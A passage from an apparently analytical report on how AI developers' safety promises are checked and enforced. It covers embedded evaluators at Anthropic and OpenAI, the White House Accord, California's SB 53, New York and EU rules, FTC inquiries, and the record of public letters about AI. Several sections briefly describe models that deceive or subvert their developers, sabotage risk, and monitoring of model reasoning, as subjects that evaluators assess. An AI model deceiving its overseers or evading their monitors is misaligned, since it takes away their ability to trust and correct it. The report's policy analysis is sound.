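| Second | More information | Yes, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly | None named in October |
| Third | Nearly everything an employee can | Yes, on similar terms to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. It has kept its pledge with one evaluator and started smaller arrangements with others. The pledge will be harder to keep when METR wants to publish something that could drive away Anthropic's customers.

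### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo, which tests whether models deceive the people who run them, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
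- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what it can conclude.

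A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns from talking to staff. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off one of its monitoring systems for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this unless it establishes the fact independently, perhaps from system logs, or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell them what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes conversations with staff much less useful as evidence, and those conversations are one of the main things an evaluator gains by working on site.

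METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample versions of the model saved during the run, along with records of the model's actions and of what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

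Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models and will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire may have refused because it cares about its independence, but a firm that helps a developer fix its models shouldn't also certify that they are safe.

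### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. But he argues that they don't meet the commitment Altman made in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, which he finds plausible, and didn't mention Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat from Altman's pledge to the weaker Accord, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. He reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

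The terms support his reading. METR's staff at Anthropic start with access to roughly what a risk assessment team can see, except for three categories. OpenAI gives its assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. An employee who notices something odd in one project can usually check for it in the next. But METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only one training run, so following a lead to another run would probably require a new agreement.

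OpenAI can answer that it calls this a first phase and that Altman never said when employee-like access would begin. The company has so far fallen short of his promise, but it is too early to say that it has broken it. The arrangement also has some advantages over Anthropic's, in which only METR has the widest access. Several organisations are examining OpenAI at once, each with a defined task, so one may find what another misses.

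### The dates due after December

On 3 December officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended on its behalf. The White House then announced the milestones, according to CNA (2026):

- **Due by 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces a process for putting its internal controls in place.
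- **Due by 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board meets to review compliance with the accord.

These dates make the accord easier to check, but some of its promises are worded more weakly than others. The companies "committed" to having the minimum standards but only "will aim to" have the board committee meet. A company whose committee hasn't met by February could say that it had tried. The companies must announce their process for internal controls, but the White House's statement includes no requirement that they name their auditors. The order is also odd, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check.

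| Company | Promise | Delivery by early December 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators with employee-like access; the accord | Six METR staff inside the company, a narrower review by SecureBio, early work with Faculty | How long METR's access lasts, and how Anthropic treats damaging findings |
| OpenAI | To match Anthropic's pledge; the accord | Agreements with four assessors, including six Apollo staff for four months | When, or whether, any assessor gets employee-like access |
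| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | The accord | Took part in the meeting that set the dates | Who will audit them, and what the auditors may see and publish |

Any of the four companies in the last row may have hired an auditor without saying so, because the accord lets a company keep its audits private. They can also satisfy the accord without giving anyone employee-like access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the accord should give people more confidence that AI will work as intended, according to The Western Journal, but that confidence would be easier to justify once an auditor has reported.

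### What an evaluator inside can do

An embedded evaluator can shorten the delay before rivals notice a broken promise. In the repeated game between two firms, the length of that delay often decided the outcome. An evaluator who could read OpenAI's quarterly budget reviews might have reported the shortfall on its compute pledge in the first autumn, without any employee having to risk their shares by talking to a reporter.

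The evaluator has to publish quickly for this to work. If METR finds a breach in March but rivals and customers don't learn of it until September, they are no better off for those six months, which is why METR asked for timely publication. The arrangement also has to cover more than one company. Anthropic's rivals can now learn something about whether Anthropic keeps its word, but Anthropic can't learn the same about them unless they let evaluators in too. This may be one reason Amodei wants governments to make the practice compulsory.

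Access also gives evaluators better evidence. Before METR had this access, its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse and poorly framed, and it knew from its own research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Someone with access to Anthropic's systems could compare the answers with records of how staff use the model.

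The review is also good evidence of METR's independence, because it shows that METR was willing to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needed, though METR had less access to lose at the time.

Evaluators can also make redactions more trustworthy. Anthropic let METR read its unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. METR (2026) then judged the redactions against four criteria and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see. Readers still had to trust METR, rather than Anthropic, about what the missing passages contained.

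### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would rather have METR inside than not, but he thinks the comparison with banks is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners who can draw on decades of experience. Employee-level access also gives the team as much to read as an employee has, and Krell expects it to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and to leave some things unread.

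He sells security services, so he may favour more auditing, but the staffing figures support his view. Apollo's six people will spend a combined 24 months of working time at OpenAI assessing four claims, or about six months of one person's time per claim. That may be enough to find a serious problem in the records they examine. It is hardly enough to confirm one of the claims, that models never attempted subversion anywhere in the company. A finding of misconduct would therefore be much more informative than a clean report.

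There aren't many qualified evaluators. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and all six signers of the accord are due to have an outside auditor by the end of December. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rapid growth in the number of auditors without a loss of quality, and warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise. They propose four levels of assurance, each giving more confidence in the findings than the last. They recommend the first as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say the higher levels still need technical preparation, and they don't expect the leading companies to reach the top level soon.

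### Choosing and paying the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. Payment adds to the problem. National Law Review notes that an auditor hired and paid by a company is in a different position from one appointed by a government agency, although the hired auditor may still do useful work. Even an unpaid evaluator can come to depend on a company for access, which people who study AI value highly.

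Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and writes a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even though the biggest risks were outside the scope. If the same firm helped design the controls, it is assessing its own work. Desai would require auditors to disclose their business with a company before auditing it, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind, so such rules could bring it customers, but financial auditors already work under similar rules.

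The signers could adopt these rules at their regular meetings without waiting for a law. They could also agree to let someone else choose the auditor, for example by paying into a common fund whose managers assign evaluators to companies. An evaluator would then have less to fear from giving a company a bad report.

### Secrets that bear on safety

Some information is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Companies and evaluators have argued over such information before, according to a person familiar with past dealings quoted by CNA. Model architecture is the clearest case. Developers and evaluators often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a company designed a model whose reasoning nobody could read, competitors would want to know how the design worked, and the public would have good reason to know that monitoring had become harder. Redacting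 everything about the architecture could hide both.

METR can object publicly to such a redaction, and Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. This is a safeguard, because a reader who learns that METR disputes a redaction will become suspicious of the company, but the reader still won't know what the redaction hides. An outside referee who could read the disputed passage and order its release would be more useful. A company could also let evaluators publish what a design means for safety while keeping the technical details secret.

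### Who can end the access

No law prevented Anthropic or OpenAI from sending away the evaluators they admitted in autumn 2026, whereas bank supervisors have a legal right to stay even when they find a problem. Apollo's assessment ends after four months unless OpenAI extends it. Amodei promised "ongoing" access, which is stronger, but Anthropic made that promise voluntarily and has withdrawn others. Either company could also keep its evaluators but make them less effective by moving sensitive work to systems the evaluators can't see.

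A company that expects to break a promise can also rewrite it before the evaluator reports. As with climate targets, METR's reports would therefore need to record each commitment Anthropic withdrew and how close the company was to breaking it.

The companies could make evaluators' access harder to withdraw by promising several months' notice before ending or narrowing it, and by guaranteeing that evaluators can publish a final report afterwards. A company that wanted to hide something would then have to keep giving evaluators access for months or break its promise of a fixed notice period.

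## When a promise becomes law

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework has also broken California law. The state's legislators codified the frameworks, turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Under older laws, regulators and investors can also sue a company that misled them about safety, and a company can build a promise into its own structure so that its directors have to answer for it.

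### What California requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. He then convened a group of experts to work out another approach (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The legislators wrote in the bill that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

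Most of the duties apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without real human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

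The framework has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so even a framework that scores 8% on SaferAI's criteria might satisfy the law.

Under SB 53, a company that releases a new model must at the same time publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved in them. This rule would probably have settled the dispute over when Google should have published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law exempts a release only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and Google would have had trouble arguing that this was the main purpose of a release to everyone.

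A company can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody and caused modest damage, its developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its controls. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over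 recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force told the whole industry in October 2026 to report incidents immediately.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They can report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, and the company can't use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. These provisions don't cover talking to reporters, which is how the public learned that OpenAI had fallen short of its compute pledge.

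### Ostrel deletes a safeguard

Suppose SB 53 applies to Ostrel, the invented developer, and Ostrel's framework promises outside testers thirty days with every new model. On 1 March the chief executive deletes the promise.

Ostrel has until 31 March to publish the new framework and its justification. The law sets no standard for what counts as a good reason, so Ostrel could write only that rivals release their models faster. It doesn't need anyone's approval or have to give notice. It could release an untested model on 2 March, four weeks before the new text is due. But its report on that model would have to describe the role of outside evaluators, so an attentive reader could learn of the change on the day of the release. Ostrel also has to keep a passage on outside assessment in its framework, though it could write there that it will decide case by case.

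| What Ostrel does | Does it violate SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Deletes the promise on 1 March, then publishes the new text and a reason by 31 March | No |
| Deletes the promise and gives no reason | Yes, because it must publish a justification |
| Gives testers only four days in February, while the promise is still in force | Yes, because it must follow its own framework |
| Gives testers four days in February and claims it gave them thirty | Yes, for the short test and for the false claim |

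Only California's attorney general can sue Ostrel over these violations, for up to $1 million each. SB 53 gives no one the power to restore the safeguard or stop the release. An employee on the testing team can report Ostrel, but rivals and campaigners can do little more than send evidence to the attorney general. But the banks that put a thirty-day test in their contracts can refuse to take the model.

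The fine itself is small. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), which is about $1 million every 16 minutes. A state lawsuit would probably hurt such a company more through bad publicity and the documents it would have to hand over. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic wrote that under the law these commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but the Ostrel example shows that a company can still abandon them openly.

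### What New York and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so she agreed changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. The amended act is much closer to California's law than the original bill was. Large developers must publish frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

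New York gives companies less time to report an incident than California does, 72 hours according to the governor's office. It also creates an AI office with the power to write rules inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. California's attorney general can enforce a framework only as the company wrote it, while New York's regulator may be able to specify what a framework must contain, depending on the extent of its rulemaking power.

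In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover ($1.2 billion on turnover of $40 billion) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

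The code's safety chapter is more demanding than SB 53. Signers must bring in independent evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already known to be safe. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic signed the code, so in Europe it still has a promise that resembles the pause pledge it dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must explain them to the Commission's AI Office. The code requires less public disclosure than SB 53, because signers send their frameworks to the AI Office and the public may see only a summary, or nothing.

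### When a broken promise is a misleading statement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that makes a deceptive claim to consumers, even if no law required the claim. For example, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting a binding order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order.

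To treat a broken promise as deceptive, the FTC has to show that it was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choices. A company that meant its promise but later changed its mind can argue that the promise was honest when made. Mira Murati's reported remark that OpenAI's compute commitment had never been realistic would be useful evidence against that defence. But the FTC would also have to show that customers cared how OpenAI divided its chips, and probably few people chose ChatGPT for that reason. A false claim that a product had passed a safety test would be a much easier case.

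The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others for possible unfair and deceptive practices, which can include misleading the public about what a product can do, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On 14 October, it sent each of the two companies a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, as Curi reported. The agency can use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

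On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November the agency had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony. The inquiry also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. If regulators regularly obtain evaluators' notes, some companies may become less willing to give evaluators access.

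States have similar laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

Investors have a separate remedy. A company files a registration statement when it sells shares to the public, and buyers can sue if the statement is false about something important or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. In its filing, made public on 26 October, Anthropic refers 42 times to the "Company Purpose" of benefiting humanity but also writes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", according to the L.A. Times. The risk disclosures run to more than 90 pages, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets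 Stage For AI IPOs*. Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim that the company misled them. Investors can also recover only their own financial losses, so they would have little to sue for if Anthropic dropped a safeguard and its shares rose.

### Promises in a company's structure

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. A stock-market listing would let far more investors sue. But courts generally accept any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, so a shareholder would rarely win just by showing that the company put growth ahead of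 safety.

According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose three of the company's seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 51% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but the nomination needs approval from a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The trustees have no financial interest in their special share and can't sell it, so higher profits give them no personal reason to relax a safeguard.

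The arrangement protects Anthropic's promises from outside investors much better than from its founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge while the trust was in place.

Outsiders have more power over OpenAI, because it began as a charity and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its October 2025 restructuring, and both used that leverage to obtain conditions. Under these conditions, a safety committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can order the company to halt a release, and the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety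 and security. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped to fund it, had no such leverage. He sued over its departure from its non-profit mission and lost, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

### Do companies promise less when the law binds them?

A company that faces a fine for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. SB 53 strengthens this incentive because it penalises a company for failing to meet its own standards, but not for setting them low.

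Anthropic's response to SB 53 suggests that a company can keep a voluntary pledge outside the law's requirements. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. It wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, even where it went beyond the law or differed from it. Two months later, the company removed the pause pledge from the voluntary document. If it had used one document for both purposes, the law would have required it to publish a justification for the change, but it gave its reasons without being required to.

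Other facts fit the objection less well. Holden Karnofsky began arguing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law can't have started it. The legally binding compliance framework was also broader than the voluntary policy on cyber, radiological and nuclear threats. It covered all three when Anthropic published it, and the company removed them from the voluntary policy in February 2026.

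Keeping two documents may not fully separate them in law either. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. The ban on misleading statements covers all of a developer's claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

The stock-market filing is better evidence that companies choose their words more cautiously when they can be sued. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would unilaterally delay pre-training by at least six weeks. A company that commits to little in a legal document may still do more.

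Legislators can set minimum requirements that a company can't avoid by leaving them out of its framework, as the European code does with its provision for outside evaluators. But to set a minimum, officials have to know which safeguards are worth having, which is why California's legislators left so much to the developers.

### How law can undo a pledge

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down alone makes no such agreement. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six weeks, a court could treat this as a deal to limit output. Judges usually condemn such deals without weighing their benefits. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

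Even a public pledge to slow down if rivals do the same carries some risk, because it could look like an invitation to collude. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, over remarks to investors that the agency regarded as an offer to end a price war with a rival. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord doesn't exempt its signers from antitrust law. Companies could ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement, or ask Congress for an exemption.

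Antitrust is a weaker excuse for refusing other kinds of joint promise. Agreeing to test models the same way, report incidents or give evaluators access doesn't limit what companies sell. Courts also weigh the benefits of common standards against any harm to competition.

A legal duty can also disappear faster than a voluntary promise. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. This duty partly overlapped with the voluntary White House commitments of that July. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, while the commitments stayed in place.

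A law could even end those commitments early, since they apply only until regulations on the same subjects take effect. If Congress passed a weak law, a company could claim that its stronger promise had ended, and if a later Congress repealed the law, neither would remain. Legislators could prevent this by stating that the law sets a minimum and does not replace existing commitments, and companies could promise to keep their pledges wherever they go further than the law.

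The state laws face a similar threat. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). His order can't repeal SB 53, but Congress could override the law, which by its own terms doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Anthropic has asked for a federal law that would make it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a law that banned only lying, a developer could break its framework without penalty as long as it admitted doing so.

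## What public letters about AI achieved

Nobody can sue a laboratory for ignoring a public letter, and the signers usually have no power over the people they address. A letter can still have an effect in four ways. Signers may change their own conduct. The people addressed may do what the signers ask. People who thought their view was rare may learn from the list of names that many others share it. And governments may take up a subject they would otherwise have left alone.

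Showing that a view is widely held can change behaviour by itself. Suppose most engineers at three laboratories privately want more time for safety work, but each thinks the others want to race. Nobody speaks up, and each laboratory races because it expects the others to. If the engineers all sign the same public letter, each learns what the others think and knows that they have learned it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. It helps most in a stag hunt, a situation in which each party benefits from restraint only if the others also show it.

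The table shows how seven letters had fared by early December 2026.

| Letter | Deadline | Did the people addressed do it? | Rule or institution that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | An immediate pause of six months | No | None of its own, though European legislators cited it |
| Statement on AI Extinction Risk, May 2023 | None | It asked for no particular act | None of its own, though two leaders quoted it when proposing institutions |
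| Right to Warn, June 2024 | None | In part | Protection for some staff in California law |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | End of 2026 | No sign of it in late November | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None | No | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None | Not in the form requested | None |
| Leaders' declaration at the UN, September 2026 | None | In small part | None, though the Paris Call cites it |

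### Who paused in 2023

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Other signers saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The text leaked before its planned release, and people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported on the letter, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

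No laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI came closest, but probably not because of the letter. Sam Altman said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, and a developer needs time to gather chips and data for a much larger model. By November, Altman said OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

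In May 2023, during the proposed pause, Google said it was training a model called Gemini. It announced the finished models in December and reported that the largest beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. So Google was probably training a model more powerful than GPT-4, which the signers had asked laboratories not to do.

Elon Musk registered the company that became xAI on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. He announced it in July, when the pause would still have been running, and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. By xAI's own figures, the model was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk doesn't seem to have broken the terms he had asked others to accept. But a pause would have helped him catch up with the companies he wanted to stop. He had also warned about AI for years, so he may still have been sincere in signing.

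The request didn't affect Emad Mostaque's company either. Stability AI released new language models in April 2023, but they were far smaller than GPT-4.

Bengio changed his own work much more. He turned his research towards safety, chaired the international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley, and founded LawZero, a research organisation for safer AI. He has said that ChatGPT changed his mind about how soon the dangers might arrive. That would explain both why he signed and why he changed his work, so the change should not be credited to his signature.

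Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed 37 early signers for *Why They're Worried* and found that many neither expected a pause nor advocated one. Some wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, some wanted to hurry regulators, and others hoped to get the public's attention. Many were not mainly worried about human extinction. Both researchers were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote the paper for a course, and it had not been peer-reviewed. But they published it about two months after the letter, before the six months were up, so the signers weren't making excuses for a failure.

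These answers make it harder to call the letter a failure just because no one paused. They also show a weakness of long lists of names, since a laboratory that suspected many signers didn't want a pause had little reason to take the request literally.

### Whether the pause letter started the debate

The organisers claimed a larger effect on public opinion and politics. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. It listed what had happened since: a stricter draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls that showed widespread concern. The Decoder reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, counted the letter as a success despite the lack of a pause because it had brought the dangers into the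 mainstream. Another signer made a similar argument in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, but admitted that a six-month pause had been unrealistic.

All of those events followed the letter, but they also followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 news articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch. Journalists also linked AI more closely with danger and gave more space to experts and political leaders.

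The pause letter appeared four months into that second half-year. It may have contributed to the rise, but a comparison of two half-years can't show how much. Even a daily count of articles would leave doubt, because reporters were already writing about GPT-4, which had come out two weeks before the letter.

It is also hard to tell from polls whether the letter changed public opinion. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. The figure was still about half in 2025. But between the first two polls, many Americans had tried ChatGPT or seen someone else use it, and the letter was one of many things they could have read about AI.

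Documents in which officials cite the letter are better evidence. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, referred to the letter within days when urging governments to adopt UNESCO's ethical principles for AI. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a letter in response. They shared some of the signers' concerns but thought parts of the original letter were alarmist. They promised rules for very powerful AI and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to call a world summit.

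The pause letter therefore helped to put the subject before at least one legislature. The AI Act would probably have covered such models without the letter, since EU member states had already added general-purpose AI to their draft in December 2022. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, was unimpressed with the first six months. "No new laws have passed," he wrote, and no large company had agreed to disclose its training data.

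### One sentence about extinction

Around 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* at its launch in May 2023, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody senior from Meta. The statement contained no specific request, so it could work mainly by showing that the worry was common among experts and by giving politicians something to quote.

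Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in her annual address in September 2023 and proposed a panel of experts on AI like the UN's climate panel. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it that October when he announced an AI safety institute. The UN created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests frontier models.

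It is not clear that the statement led to either institution. Sunak's government had announced a taskforce on large AI models in mid-March 2023, before either letter, and gave it £100 million in April. That taskforce became the institute. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement appeared, but he had already discussed extreme risks with the heads of the same three companies in May. More plausibly, the statement helped him justify a summit about catastrophic danger, and it might have made it harder for other governments to dismiss the subject. Many people besides von der Leyen had recommended a UN panel modelled on the climate panel.

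The company heads who signed kept building more powerful models. Signing didn't commit them to stopping, and most of them argued that careful companies should stay at the front of AI development.

### Hype, distraction and an unclear request

Some researchers complained that the 2023 letters advertised the products they warned about. When a thousand experts warn that chatbots may soon outsmart humanity, they also tell the public that chatbots are extraordinary. The Future of Life Institute replied that AI systems could already compete with people at many tasks and that no law of nature prevented stronger ones, though it accepted that it might be wrong. That reply addressed whether the danger was real, but even an accurate warning can help a company's sales.

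According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually every critic of the two letters raised some version of the concern that they drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Four researchers whose paper on language models as "stochastic parrots" was cited in the pause letter responded within days that regulators should focus on exploited workers, synthetic media and the power of a few companies. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* linked the pause letter to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions.

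The institute replied that one can worry about both, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI law and for action against misleading claims about AI. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with signers support that reply. The signers named job losses, misinformation and the power of large companies among their fears, much as the critics did.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used three survey experiments with 10,800 people to test the claim that warnings about AI catastrophes distract from AI's present harms. Participants who read headlines about catastrophes became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about readers, but it doesn't settle what happens in a parliament, where members have limited hours for hearings and a summit on extreme risks can displace one on discrimination.

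*Measuring the Machine* reports that Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Critics who share this suspicion think company heads talk about distant dangers to steer legislators away from regulating the products they sell today. The suspicion was reasonable because three company heads signed the statement, but it applies poorly to Bengio and other academics, who had no such products.

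Others doubted that anyone could carry out the pause. The signers didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4" or propose a way to check compliance. The institute answered that a limit could apply to the computation used in a training run. Lawmakers later used roughly this measure to decide which models to regulate. The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Grok's development supports this, since xAI took almost eight months after registering to produce a first version, which was weaker than GPT-4. But a laboratory that was already close behind could have gained a good deal by ignoring the pause.

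### Thirteen people who wanted to warn the public

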